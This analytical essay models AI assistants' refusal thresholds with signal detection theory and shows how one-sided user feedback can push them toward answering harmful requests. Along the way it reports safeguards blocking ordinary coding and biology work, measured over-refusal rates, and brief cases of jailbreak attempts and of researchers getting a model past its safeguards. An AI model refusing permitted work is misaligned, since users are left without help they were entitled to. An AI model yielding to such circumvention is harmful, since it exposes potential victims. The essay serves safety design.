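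Even if all 62 had been harmful, that would be about one for every two million exchanges, which suggests that biological misuse was extremely rare among the contractors. But this figure isn't a base rate for a public product, because the contractors were doing paid work and may behave quite differently from the public, and because the count omits anything Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The share of harmful requests is unlikely to have risen eightfold. Bans also cover people using the service from unsupported regions, better detection leads to more bans, and one banned account may have sent a single request or thousands.

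### When the threshold changes the base rate

The formula treats π as fixed, but what people ask an assistant depends on what it will answer. If it becomes known for answering questions about hiding a tracking app, more people who want to hide one will turn to it. If that raised π from 1% to 3%, the best threshold in the running example would fall from 0.50 to 0.13. A developer who had raised the threshold because harmful requests seemed rare would then have helped make them more common.

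Strict refusals can discourage people from making harmful requests, so a low π measured under a strict threshold may understate how many would arrive under a looser one. There is little public evidence on the size of this effect, so a developer who loosens the threshold should then measure π again.

Benign users respond to the threshold too. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened so often. If such users left, the harmful share of the remaining traffic would rise only slightly. Losing a tenth of all benign requests would raise π from 1% to 1.1% and lower c* by less than 0.04.

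Determined users can also keep trying. Anthropic expects adversaries to be motivated to get around Fable 5's safeguards because the model's abilities are valuable to them. At the running example's hit rate, someone who sent three versions of a harmful request would get at least one answer about 40% of the time if each version had an independent chance. The figure could be lower because real rewordings resemble one another, but it could also rise as users get better at rewording. Charging for each attempt is one deterrent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

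### What the two costs include

F and M are both differences. F is how much worse off a benign user is after a refusal than after an answer, so it shrinks when the user still gets decent help. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a rough idea of this loss for Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards rerouted to a weaker model. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the loss cleanly. If rerouting halved F, it would justify lowering the threshold by 0.23 in the running example.

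M is likewise the harm an answer adds to what the user could have done anyway. The size of that added harm was at issue in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. By that account, Fable 5's answers added almost no harm. Yet the US government imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended its two newest models for more than two weeks. The company then trained a stricter classifier, accepting that it would flag more benign coding requests.

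A missed harm can hurt a company far more, or far less, than it hurts anyone else. If a model helps someone with a stalking app, for example, it might do terrible damage to one person without the company ever finding out. Whoever sets M/F has to choose whose losses to count, because measurement can't settle that question.

### One cost ratio or several

A single ratio is hard to defend when one harmful request is for a fake bank message and another is for a more contagious virus. Counting each as 22 false refusals gives too much weight to the first or far too little to the second. An average hides this difference. Suppose 990 of the running example's 1,000 harmful requests each count 12 times as much as a false refusal, and the other ten each count 1,000 times as much. The average is still about 22, so a threshold of 0.5 still looks right.

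Separate thresholds for different kinds of harm work better than a single threshold. Suppose the ten severe requests all concern one topic, which accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, and d′ is 3 everywhere. The formula then gives c* = −0.77 for that topic and 0.70 for everything else.

| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser harms missed | 157 | 211 |
| Severe harms missed | 1.6 | 0.1 |
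| False refusals | 2,252 | 1,582 |
| Total cost, counted in false refusals | about 5,720 | about 4,230 |

Total loss falls by about a quarter, and the assistant refuses fewer benign users overall. But it refuses 23% of those who ask about the sensitive topic, instead of 2.3%.

Anthropic treats cybersecurity requests similarly, sorting them into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the "prohibited" category, such as ransomware, even though defenders regularly use a few of the techniques in it. They also block high-risk work, such as writing exploits, until Anthropic can better check who is asking. Many low-risk requests get through, but the safety margin blocks a large fraction of them. The classifiers are not intended to block ordinary debugging or patching.

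The system's sensitivity matters as well as the severity of the harm. A single system's performance can vary widely even within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier account of Anthropic's safeguards, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general exam collection but 26.05% from a collection of much harder ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the system had trouble interpreting the harder questions.

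When harm is severe and sensitivity is low, the formula gives a threshold at which almost everyone is refused. With π at 1% and a missed harm counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the best threshold means refusing 23% of benign requests when d′ is 3, 56% when d′ is 2, and 96% when d′ is 1. By this reasoning, it made sense for Anthropic to launch Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked, and to block less once it had a classifier that better separated harmful requests from benign ones.

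Separate thresholds work only if the system can identify the type of each request. Some models don't appear to become stricter as the risk grows. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts at several levels of risk, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. People with harmful aims will also try to disguise their requests as ones from a more lenient category.

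Splitting traffic into categories leaves less data on each, and the worst harms are the rarest. If one exchange in two million really involved biological misuse, a threshold of 0.5 would be right only if each missed case counted nearly half a million times as much as a false refusal. Someone who fears a pandemic could easily defend a higher ratio. But neither the base rate nor the harm from a missed case is known to within a factor of ten, so the threshold for catastrophic harms rests on judgement, and the formula is mainly useful for getting developers to state their assumptions.

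## Finding out which decisions ever receive feedback

Feedback can keep an assistant near a chosen refusal threshold only if people react to both wrongful refusals and harmful help, and they seldom react to harmful help. When an assistant helps a man track his girlfriend's phone, only he sees the reply, and he is satisfied with it.

### Who reacts to each outcome

The next table goes through the four outcomes for the running example, in which 20% of refused users object.

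| Outcome | Cases per 100,000 requests | Who reacts | What the reaction is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal | 2,252 | About 450 users object; the rest give up or leave | Points the right way, and may explain why the request was harmless |
| Correct refusal | 841 | About 170 users object; hardly anyone gives thanks | Points the wrong way |
| Missed harm | 159 | The user gives thanks or stays silent; a victim rarely knows an assistant was involved | Thanks point the wrong way, and silence looks like success |
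| Benign request answered | 96,748 | Most users move on; some complain about quality, and a few give thanks | Mostly concerns how good the answer was, not whether to answer |

The most useful objections point to something in the request that anyone can check. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a child process, gets a refusal, and replies that a process is just a running program. A reviewer can confirm this from the request, and the correction applies to everyone who asks the same thing. An objection like "I'm a nurse" is less useful because anyone can type it and the reviewer usually can't verify it.

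A bare thumbs-down after a refusal may not indicate whether the refusal was correct. In the running example, harmful requests make up 27% of objections, the same as their share of all refusals. If correctly refused users objected half as often as other refused users, about 16% of objections would still come from people with harmful requests.

Correct refusals rarely earn thanks because the people they protect aren't in the conversation. If an assistant refuses to write a fake bank message to someone's grandmother, she never learns of the refusal, but the grandson who asked for the message may well complain. Peng and colleagues used a language model to check the negative reactions in WildChat and found about 572 in which the user had objected to a valid refusal. These were a small share of the 186,000 graded replies, but correcting them greatly changed how the reward model scored refusals.

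When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, any feedback it gets is likely to be praise. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of users' prompts in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. In both, prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Many of those in LMSYS were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it past its safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it to give more harmful help. Training that treats this praise as a sign of quality will reward the model for having been manipulated.

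Users give no feedback on most benign answers. The heart reactions that Han and colleagues studied at Meta were concentrated in conversations where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. Users often sent one to end a conversation warmly. Someone who has just had a cholesterol reading explained is unlikely to send a heart, so even the rare positive feedback is little help in learning about most of the requests that an assistant was right to answer.

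### Missing, misleading and uninformed feedback

These reactions have three different faults, and collecting more of them doesn't fix any of the three.

When users give no feedback on a reply, the developer has to decide how to treat it. Peng and colleagues discarded most replies without a clear reaction. Han and colleagues labelled every reply as having received a heart or not, so silence counted against the reply. A developer might also treat the absence of a complaint as success, which in the running example would mark nearly all 159 missed harms as good answers. The developer can't use any of these rules to find out which of the silent users got dangerous help.

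Misleading feedback is worse than no feedback for a learner that treats it as correct. If twice as many fraudsters complained, the learner would have twice as much evidence for the wrong conclusion. Someone has to recognise those complaints and reverse or remove them.

Other feedback is honest but comes from someone who can't see what the decision depends on. Suppose one in twenty people who ask a particular question about a virus wants to hurt someone. That is above the running example's cut-off of 1 in 23, so the assistant should refuse all twenty. The nineteen honest people could object, and each would be right about their own request. But none of them can see who else asks the same question, so their objections can't show that the threshold is wrong.

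A satisfied user can be equally uninformed. An office worker might ask for help with an urgent payment request that she believes came from her manager, and give the assistant's draft a good rating. If a fraudster wrote the request, she may not find out for weeks, and by then she has no reason to change her rating.

### What conversation logs show

Explicit praise is rare in conversation logs, but the overall rate of feedback varies between them. Peng and colleagues found that 17% of follow-up messages in their WildChat sample were negative and 1% were positive. They also read 200 of the messages themselves and found that about 86% of those without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, while the other 14% were follow-up questions on the same subject.

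Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and found far more feedback than Peng and colleagues did. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. The WildChat sample is small, but chance alone can't explain the gap between the two studies. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for explicit feedback.

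Automatic labelling can also miss much of the feedback users give. Liu and colleagues' detector found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback by the annotators' standard. This makes it hard to say how often refused users object. If someone rewords a refused request and adds an innocent reason, one method might count this as an objection and another as a new request.

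In the same study, refusals were about as rare among replies that drew negative feedback as among randomly chosen replies, which suggests that complaints are not largely about refusals. The researchers concluded that users mostly give feedback on unsatisfactory answers.

That conclusion is plausible for complaints as a whole. The comparison is weaker evidence that refused users complain no more than others, partly because each group contained so few refusals. The researchers also used their automatic detector to pick out the negative replies, so that group probably included many replies nobody had complained about, while the random group included complaints the detector had missed. Both errors would make the two groups look more alike than they were. The users were unusual too, since people on LMSYS had come to test chatbots and WildChat users received free access in exchange for sharing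 their conversations.

Suppose, though, that 17% of the running example's answers drew a negative follow-up. There would then be about 16,500 complaints about answers and only 620 about refusals, so less than 4% of all complaints would be about refusals. But someone who complains about a bad answer nearly always wants a better answer, not a refusal. The 620 objections to refusals might therefore be almost the only feedback on whether the assistant should have answered at all.

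The effect on the threshold would then depend on how training used the complaints. If training took account of what users wanted, the model would learn to answer more. If it recorded only whether users were unhappy, it would register complaints after 20% of refusals and 17% of answers, and such a small difference might have only a weak effect on the threshold. To predict drift, a developer therefore needs to know how much more often users complain about a refusal than about an answer to the same kind of request, not just how many complaints there are.

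Some dissatisfied users also disappear from the data. Among new users of Meta's assistant, a thumbs-down rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation and isn't specific to refusals, but too many refusals might also drive people away.

### Selective labels

Researchers in other fields have long had to learn from decisions whose results they see only some of the time. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, and the released defendants aren't a random sample of everyone the judge considered. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision system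 that people are trying to improve.

Lending has the same structure, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly a model can go wrong when the bank retrains it only on accepted applicants. In its simplest example, there are two groups, with 90% and 10% of the applicants, and everyone in both would repay. The model starts with a slight preference for the smaller group, so the bank lends only to that group. All of those borrowers repay, and retraining pushes the preference to the highest value the model allows. With data on everyone, the bank would have dropped the preference and lent to both groups.

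The bank could repeat this process forever without seeing any evidence of a mistake, even if it was rejecting 90% of good applicants, because it only sees what happens to the people it accepts. It is therefore likely to remain too strict. An assistant that learns from objections faces the opposite problem. It gets complaints from the people it refuses but doesn't find out when it answers a request it should have refused, so it is likely to become too lenient.

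### Apple tasting

Computer science offers a closer parallel. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that gets feedback only on the items it accepts. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that fits refusals better. In it, someone sorting apples tastes each one before discarding it, and so finds out whether it was rotten. The sorter sends the other apples to market untasted and never learns which of them were bad. Discarding an apple corresponds to refusing a request, and sending a rotten one to market corresponds to a missed harm.

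The theory puts a price on the missing feedback. Take a learner that, if told the truth after every decision, would make at most M₊ false refusals and M₋ missed harms. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to adapt it to one-sided feedback. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) report in *Apple Tasting*, the expected number of mistakes over T requests is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

If M₊ and M₋ are both 10, full feedback limits the learner to 20 mistakes. With one-sided feedback over 100,000 requests, the limit rises to 10 + 2√1,000,000 = 2,010. The learner has to refuse some requests that look fine, because otherwise it would get no feedback on the ones it wrongly accepts.

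A learner that gets feedback only after refusing may make many more mistakes than one that gets feedback on every decision. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests, 100 each of 100 kinds, and at most one kind is harmful. With full feedback, it can answer everything until it makes a mistake, then refuse that kind from then on, so it makes at most one mistake. With feedback only after refusals, it can test each kind by refusing it once, which leads to up to 100 false refusals. If it skips a test, it risks answering all 100 requests of a harmful kind.

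If exactly one kind of request were benign, the same one-sided feedback would be enough. The learner could refuse everything, and feedback on its first false refusal would identify the benign kind. So feedback on refusals works well for finding rare benign requests, but an assistant in ordinary use has to find rare harmful ones.

Raman and colleagues proved that when some rule sorts the requests perfectly, the number of mistakes can stay constant, grow with the square root of T, or grow in proportion to T. With full feedback, the square-root case doesn't occur. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it considers the items, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview next. This adds a case in which mistakes grow no faster than logarithmically. But the paper also proves that mistakes still grow roughly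 with the square root of T when at most one of a very large number of kinds is harmful, so choosing the order doesn't eliminate the mistakes made in looking for rare harms.

### Where the comparisons fail

A refused user's objection is less reliable feedback than the taste in apple tasting, which is always accurate. People with harmful requests object too, so an assistant that refused requests at random to learn from the reactions would annoy many benign users and still not find out which requests were harmful.

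In another respect, it is much better, because a developer that stores conversations can read a refused request and judge it, while a bank can't observe repayment on a loan it never made. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from labels that exist only for people who are accepted. Whether a request is harmful under the assistant's policy is a label of the first kind, since it doesn't depend on what the assistant decided. The developer can also check answered requests for missed harms, so audits can in principle recover much of what users leave out.

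*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. Experts estimate what would have happened, and the researchers treat their judgements as imperfect but clinically meaningful. Reviewing a refused request is usually easier, because the reviewer can apply a written policy to the text in front of them.

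The text doesn't always contain enough information to judge a request. The man who wants to track his girlfriend describes the phone as his own, so a reviewer who reads only the conversation will probably label the request benign instead of a missed harm. Reading requests reveals many mistakes that users never report, but it works least well on people who carefully hide what they want.

### Who could report a missed harm

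Victims have the strongest reason to complain, but they seldom see the conversation. Anthropic lets people report content that they received from Claude or that another user shared publicly. The form on OpenAI's *Report Content* page asks for links to the content if available. A woman who finds a tracking app on her phone has no link to the private chat in which her boyfriend learned to hide it, and she may never suspect that the chat took place.

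Users can report replies they received. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, they press thumbs-down, select an issue and choose "Safety or Legal concern". This could work when an answer shocks the user or a parent finds it on a child's phone, but it doesn't help when the person who received the answer wanted it.

Even a prompt report may get little response. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful replies about self-harm and eating disorders. The group received one response in two weeks, according to *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, and that response didn't identify the report it concerned. OpenAI may have acted on some of the others without replying. The researchers had set out to find harmful answers, knew where to report them and had copies of everything,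 and few real victims would have any of these advantages.

Journalists and campaigners can run more tests of this kind, and their findings may attract attention quickly. But they choose cases that make a point, so their tests are better for proving that a failure exists than for measuring how common it is.

Public authorities rarely contact AI companies. Anthropic received 22 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025, two of them for the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, including 146 for content and 28 emergencies. Authorities usually make these requests to investigate a person, and they needn't tell the company whether its assistant should have refused. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI reports receiving no orders that year from EU member states to act against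 illegal content or provide information under the act.

Those routes are slow as well as few. Before a fake bank message could affect training, the grandmother would have to notice the missing money, the police would have to identify her grandson and find the conversation, and someone would have to send it to the developer. A user who gets a refusal, however, can complain within seconds.

Companies' own monitoring is the most promising source of feedback because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. Automated tools accounted for about 97% of them, mostly by matching files against a database of known abuse images. Matching works because a known image looks the same each time it appears. Requests for help with fraud can be worded in many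 different ways, and there is no equivalent database for them.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company uses classifiers built from Claude models to detect policy violations more generally. If Claude wrongly classified a request as harmless, these classifiers may do the same, so monitoring could miss many of the cases the assistant missed. Classifiers are likely to do better when they have information the assistant lacked, such as a pattern that becomes clear only over several conversations.

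Investigating such patterns takes time. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic presumably knew about the earlier cases well before publication, but the report still gives an idea of how much work it takes to establish what a few users were doing.

### What refused users can do

A refused user can report the problem much more directly. Anthropic invites people to use "Send feedback" when Fable 5's safeguards keep blocking legitimate work, and it uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow the safeguards. In a statement quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company also mentions a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the notice that a request has gone to another model, and an appeal form for software developers. The people who tune the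 classifiers therefore steadily receive examples where users think the safeguards were too strict.

Reporting a suspected false positive isn't always convenient. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users learned that they had to go through a support chat and include the request's ID, the prompt and the model. The person who explained this agreed that the error message should be clearer. Still, a developer whose image request gets blocked has all of those details, which someone harmed by a request that should have been blocked does not.

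Refused users can also complain in public. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, SC Media reported a surge of complaints that the model's safeguards were blocking ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity. In June 2026, critics objected that some of Fable 5's restrictions on AI development were invisible to users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. The company expected this change to cause more false positives in the short term, because visible safeguards are easier to get around. It also said it was tuning its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests.

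Account bans give a rough idea of how many people formally appeal a decision. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received appeals equal to about 3.5% of the bans it issued, down from 5.1% in the first half of 2025, according to the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11% between the same two periods. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account to appeal and warns of slow replies, and many banned accounts may belong to people who never expected to keep them. Rewording a refused request takes far less effort than appealing a ban, so an objection rate of 20% is plausible if objections include follow-up messages but looks high if they include only formal complaints.

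At a rate of 3.5%, the running example would produce about 108 objections instead of 620, roughly 79 from people with benign requests and 29 from people with harmful ones.

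## Predicting how far and how fast the threshold moves

All the objections push the invented assistant's threshold in the same direction, whether it gets 620 or 108. To predict where the threshold will end up, we need a rule for how one piece of feedback moves it. Psychologists have proposed such rules for people and animals, and the simplest apply to refusals almost unchanged. The predictions for the invented assistant are again derived, not measured.

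### Rules for learning a threshold

In 1971 Dorfman and Biderman developed an idea of Kac's, proposing that an observer shifts the threshold by a fixed amount after feedback. The shift makes a correct response more likely or an error less likely. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* gives the general form of their model, which has a separate step for each of the four outcomes. Setting some steps to zero produces simpler rules.

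One of these learns only from correct decisions. Applied to refusals, it is

c(t + 1) = c(t) + δ × (benign request answered − correct refusal)

Here t is the request number, δ is the step size, and each bracketed outcome equals 1 if it has just happened and 0 otherwise. The assistant becomes more likely to answer after each benign request it answers, and more likely to refuse after each correct refusal.

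This rule is unstable. At c = 0.5, the invented assistant answers 96,748 benign requests for every 841 harmful ones it refuses, so the threshold rises. Correct refusals then become even rarer, and eventually the assistant answers everything. The two kinds of success balance at about c = −3.8, where the assistant refuses 99% of benign requests, but any small shift from that point keeps growing in the same direction. Stüttgen, Dietl and colleagues report in *Influence of reinforcement and its omission on trial-by-trial changes of response bias* that researchers eventually discarded the rule in its original form because of this feedback loop.

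A second rule learns only from errors:

c(t + 1) = c(t) + δ × (false refusal − missed harm)

This one settles. On average the threshold stops moving when the two errors are equally common, which means that

(1 − π) × FA(c) = π × [1 − H(c)]

Adding πH(c) to both sides turns the left side into the overall refusal rate and the right side into π. The assistant therefore refuses as many requests as there are harmful ones, though some of those it refuses are harmless. Psychologists call this probability matching. In the running example, it happens at c = 1.17, where the assistant refuses 1,000 requests, 628 of them correctly. The threshold never settles completely, because the steps don't shrink over time and each error moves it up or down.

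The third rule repairs the first by adding a leak:

c(t + 1) = γ × c(t) + δ × (benign request answered − correct refusal)

The leak factor γ is slightly below 1, so each request also pulls the threshold a little way back towards zero, the midpoint between the two curves. The threshold settles where the pull cancels the average step:

c = δ/(1 − γ) × (share of requests that are benign and answered − share that are harmful and refused)

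*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) reports that γ usually lies between 0.9 and 1 in experiments. If γ is exactly 1, the threshold drifts to infinity. A leak (γ below 1) guarantees that the threshold settles, but it can settle at a very bad level. With the paper's illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.04, the invented assistant's threshold would settle near c = 4, where the assistant refuses fewer than one harmful request in a hundred.

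Stüttgen and colleagues tested leaky rules of this kind on rats, but the rules didn't fully describe the animals' behavior. They are still a reasonable place to start, because they make it easy to see what happens when some feedback is missing.

### When every push goes the same way

Suppose the assistant learns only from objections, and each one raises c by δ. A request leads to an objection in two ways. It can be harmful, get refused and annoy its sender, which has probability q_h × π × H(c), where q_h is the objection rate after correct refusals. Or it can be benign and do the same, with probability q_b × (1 − π) × FA(c), where q_b is the objection rate after false refusals. So the expected movement per request is

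δ × [q_h·π·H(c) + q_b·(1 − π)·FA(c)]

Both terms are positive at every threshold, because each of the two bell curves always has some requests above it. The threshold therefore never stops rising, but it rises more slowly over time because an assistant that refuses less gives fewer people a reason to object.

Each row below shows what 100,000 requests would produce if the threshold stayed at that value, with 20% of refused users objecting.

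| c | Objections | Share of objections that come from correct refusals | Missed harms | Total cost, in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 619 | 27% | 159 | about 5,700 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 53% | 309 | about 7,400 |
| 1.5 | 127 | 79% | 500 | about 11,100 |
| 2.0 | 66 | 93% | 691 | about 15,200 |

Complaints fall at every step while the overall loss rises. Between the first row and the last, complaints drop by almost 90% and the loss goes up more than two and a half times. A team that judged its updates by the number of complaints would count every step as an improvement.

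As the threshold rises, false refusals disappear much faster than correct ones, so a growing share of the objections comes from people the assistant was right to refuse (third column). By c = 1.0 these people send more than half of the objections and sustain the drift that benign users started.

How long the drift takes depends on δ, the amount each objection raises c. If δ is 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration, every rise of 0.5 takes 500 objections. The number of requests the assistant must handle to collect them roughly doubles at each stage, from about 129,000 (for c to go from 0.5 to 1.0) to 284,000 (1.0 to 1.5) and then 555,000 (1.5 to 2.0). With a 3.5% objection rate, the first stage alone would take about 740,000 requests.

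None of this translates directly into weeks or months. A popular assistant may get a million requests quickly, but its developer may use only a small sample of the feedback, and a reward model can spread the influence of one complaint over many decisions. The value of δ has to account for all of these factors.

A developer could estimate δ by measuring c before and after an update and dividing the change by the number of objections used in the update. If 500 objections moved c by 0.1, δ would be 0.0002. But a test of 600 requests is too small to detect a change of 0.1 reliably, so the developer might not have a usable estimate of δ until after several updates, when the threshold had already moved a fair amount.

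A leak would eventually stop the drift, at a point that depends on when the leak acts. If it acts on every request, the threshold settles lower when objections are rarer. De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues also describe a version in which the threshold leaks only when feedback arrives. If all the feedback points one way, the threshold in this version settles at c = δ/(1 − γ), and the number of objections affects only how soon it gets there.

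The second version is probably closer to how developers train language models. Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from a reference copy. This penalty, which can also serve as a remedy for drift, applies only during training. If the second version is the right one, persuading users to complain less would slow the drift but not reduce how far the threshold eventually moves.

### Adding reports of missed harms

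Now let some feedback point the other way. Suppose someone reports a share r of missed harms, and each report lowers c by the same δ. The expected movement per request becomes

δ × [q_h·π·H(c) + q_b·(1 − π)·FA(c) − r·π·(1 − H(c))]

As c rises, the first two terms shrink and the third grows, so the three eventually cancel. The threshold drifts up when it is below that point and down when it is above, so the resting point is stable. The next table gives the resting point for several reporting rates, with 20% of refused users objecting as before. In two of the rows, the developer discards every objection to a correct refusal.

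| Missed harms reported (r) | Objections used | Resting c | Missed harms | False refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 3.2 | about 950 | fewer than 1 | about 21,000 |
| 1% | Only those to false refusals | 1.9 | about 660 | 33 | about 14,500 |
| 20% | All | 1.6 | about 550 | 91 | about 12,100 |
| 20% | Only those to false refusals | 1.2 | about 370 | about 370 | about 8,600 |
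| 100% | All | 0.9 | about 290 | about 730 | about 7,100 |

With r at 1%, the assistant ends up answering 95% of harmful requests. At such a high threshold it makes almost no false refusals, so the threshold settles where objections from the 20% of correctly refused users who object balance reports of the 1% of missed harms that someone reports. The hit rate is then close to r/(r + q_h), or 0.01/0.21, which is just under 5%. The outcome depends on how the two rates compare. If only 3.5% of refused users objected, the same 1% reporting rate would hold the threshold at about 2.3.

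When reports are scarce, discarding objections to correct refusals lowers the resting point substantially, from 3.2 to 1.9. Raising the reporting rate from 1% to 20% lowers it slightly more, but would be far harder because few victims learn that an assistant was involved.

Even if someone reported every missed harm, the threshold would not stay at 0.5. At that threshold, 100,000 requests produce 619 objections and only 159 missed harms, so objections would outnumber reports by almost four to one. To hold the threshold in place with r at 1%, each report would have to move it about 390 times as far as an objection does. If a developer added a "report harm" button and trained on both kinds of feedback with equal weight, the threshold would still climb a long way.

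### Why balanced errors are not the cheapest errors

The fourth row of the table shows the error-only rule again. False refusals and missed harms reach the developer at the same rate and move the threshold by the same amount, so the threshold settles where the two errors are equally common. The total loss there is about 49% above the minimum, even though the balance looks like a fair compromise.

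Part of the reason is that the rule gives missed harms and false refusals equal weight, although a missed harm is 22 times as bad. At c = 1.17, lowering the threshold slightly would prevent one missed harm for every 2.9 extra false refusals. Under a 22-to-1 weighting, the threshold should keep falling until preventing one more missed harm adds 22 false refusals, which happens at c = 0.5.

Weighting the two kinds of error differently only partly explains why the balanced threshold isn't the best one. If they are weighted equally, the best threshold is the one with the fewest total errors. The formula for c* puts it at ln(99)/3 = 1.53, with about 630 errors per 100,000 requests, compared with about 740 at the balanced threshold of 1.17. The two thresholds generally differ because balancing compares how many errors of each kind there are, while minimising the weighted total depends on how many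 of each kind a small change in the threshold would add or remove.

A developer might therefore try making the steps proportional to how much each kind of error counts, so that a report moves the threshold 22 times as far as an objection. If both kinds of error are equally likely to reach the developer, and objections to correct refusals don't count, the threshold settles at c = 0.39. This is slightly too strict, and a step ratio of about 14 would give the best threshold, 0.5. The loss from this mistake is only 2% in this example, but it is larger when the best threshold lies further from the midpoint. If a missed harm counted five times as much as a false refusal, the best threshold would be 1.0, but proportional steps would move the threshold only to about 0.77.

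Busemeyer and Myung (1992), in *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making*, describe a learner that avoids this problem by tracking payoffs instead of errors. It compares the payoffs from its last two decisions. If the payoff rose after the threshold moved, the learner moves the threshold further in the same direction, and if the payoff fell, it reverses direction. Some random movement keeps it from getting stuck. Myung proved in 1990 that the average threshold of such a "hill-climbing" learner converges on the best one, given certain conditions on the learning rate and the distribution of payoffs.

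But hill climbing maximizes whatever payoff it is given. If the only payoff is a penalty for each objection, the best score comes from having no objections, so the learner will move towards an assistant that never refuses. A better learning rule won't correct this if the payoff leaves out missed harms.

### One threshold or many

So far we have assumed that the assistant has a single threshold, which every objection moves. If it has a separate threshold for each topic, the drift also depends on how much an objection about one topic moves the thresholds for the others.

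In the earlier case, one sensitive topic has a threshold of −0.77 and all other topics have a threshold of 0.70. Per 100,000 requests, the sensitive topic produces about 48 objections and the other topics together produce about 430. If training keeps the topics apart, only the 48 objections about the sensitive topic move its threshold. If training teaches the model a general reluctance to refuse, all of the roughly 475 objections move that threshold, and nine in ten of them concern other topics. Objections to refused coding questions could then loosen the safeguards on viruses.

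A single threshold also implies that the assistant should stop refusing slightly harmful requests first and blatantly harmful ones last. Dong and colleagues found a different pattern in their questions about when to use a tool. Models were much more likely to approve an action that left a situation no worse than one that harmed it slightly. The size of the benefit hardly mattered. No model approved the most helpful actions reliably more often than slightly helpful ones. If refusals work similarly, a drifting assistant might start answering blatantly harmful requests at about the same time as borderline ones. The number of missed harms could still match the equation, but their average severity would be higher.

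Some replies neither refuse nor fully comply. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six types and found that changing the kind of system prompt shifted replies among all six, although the association was fairly weak (0.106 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1). An assistant could likewise learn from objections to offer a safe alternative where it used to decline, and some of the measured rise in c would then be harmless.

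### What happens if sensitivity changes too

The drift equation also assumes that d′ stays fixed. This assumption roughly fits Dong and colleagues' distillation experiments, but not their training on correct answers. Training on objections falls somewhere in between, because some objections contain real information.

Suppose the assistant learns from programmers' objections that "killing a child process" is harmless, and from many similar corrections that other benign requests are less alarming than they look. False refusals fall from 2.3% of benign requests to 0.6%, while the hit rate stays at 84.1%. The standard formulas give d′ = 3.5 and c = 0.75. Although the threshold has risen by 0.25, no more harmful requests get through, and the total loss falls from about 5,700 to 4,100.

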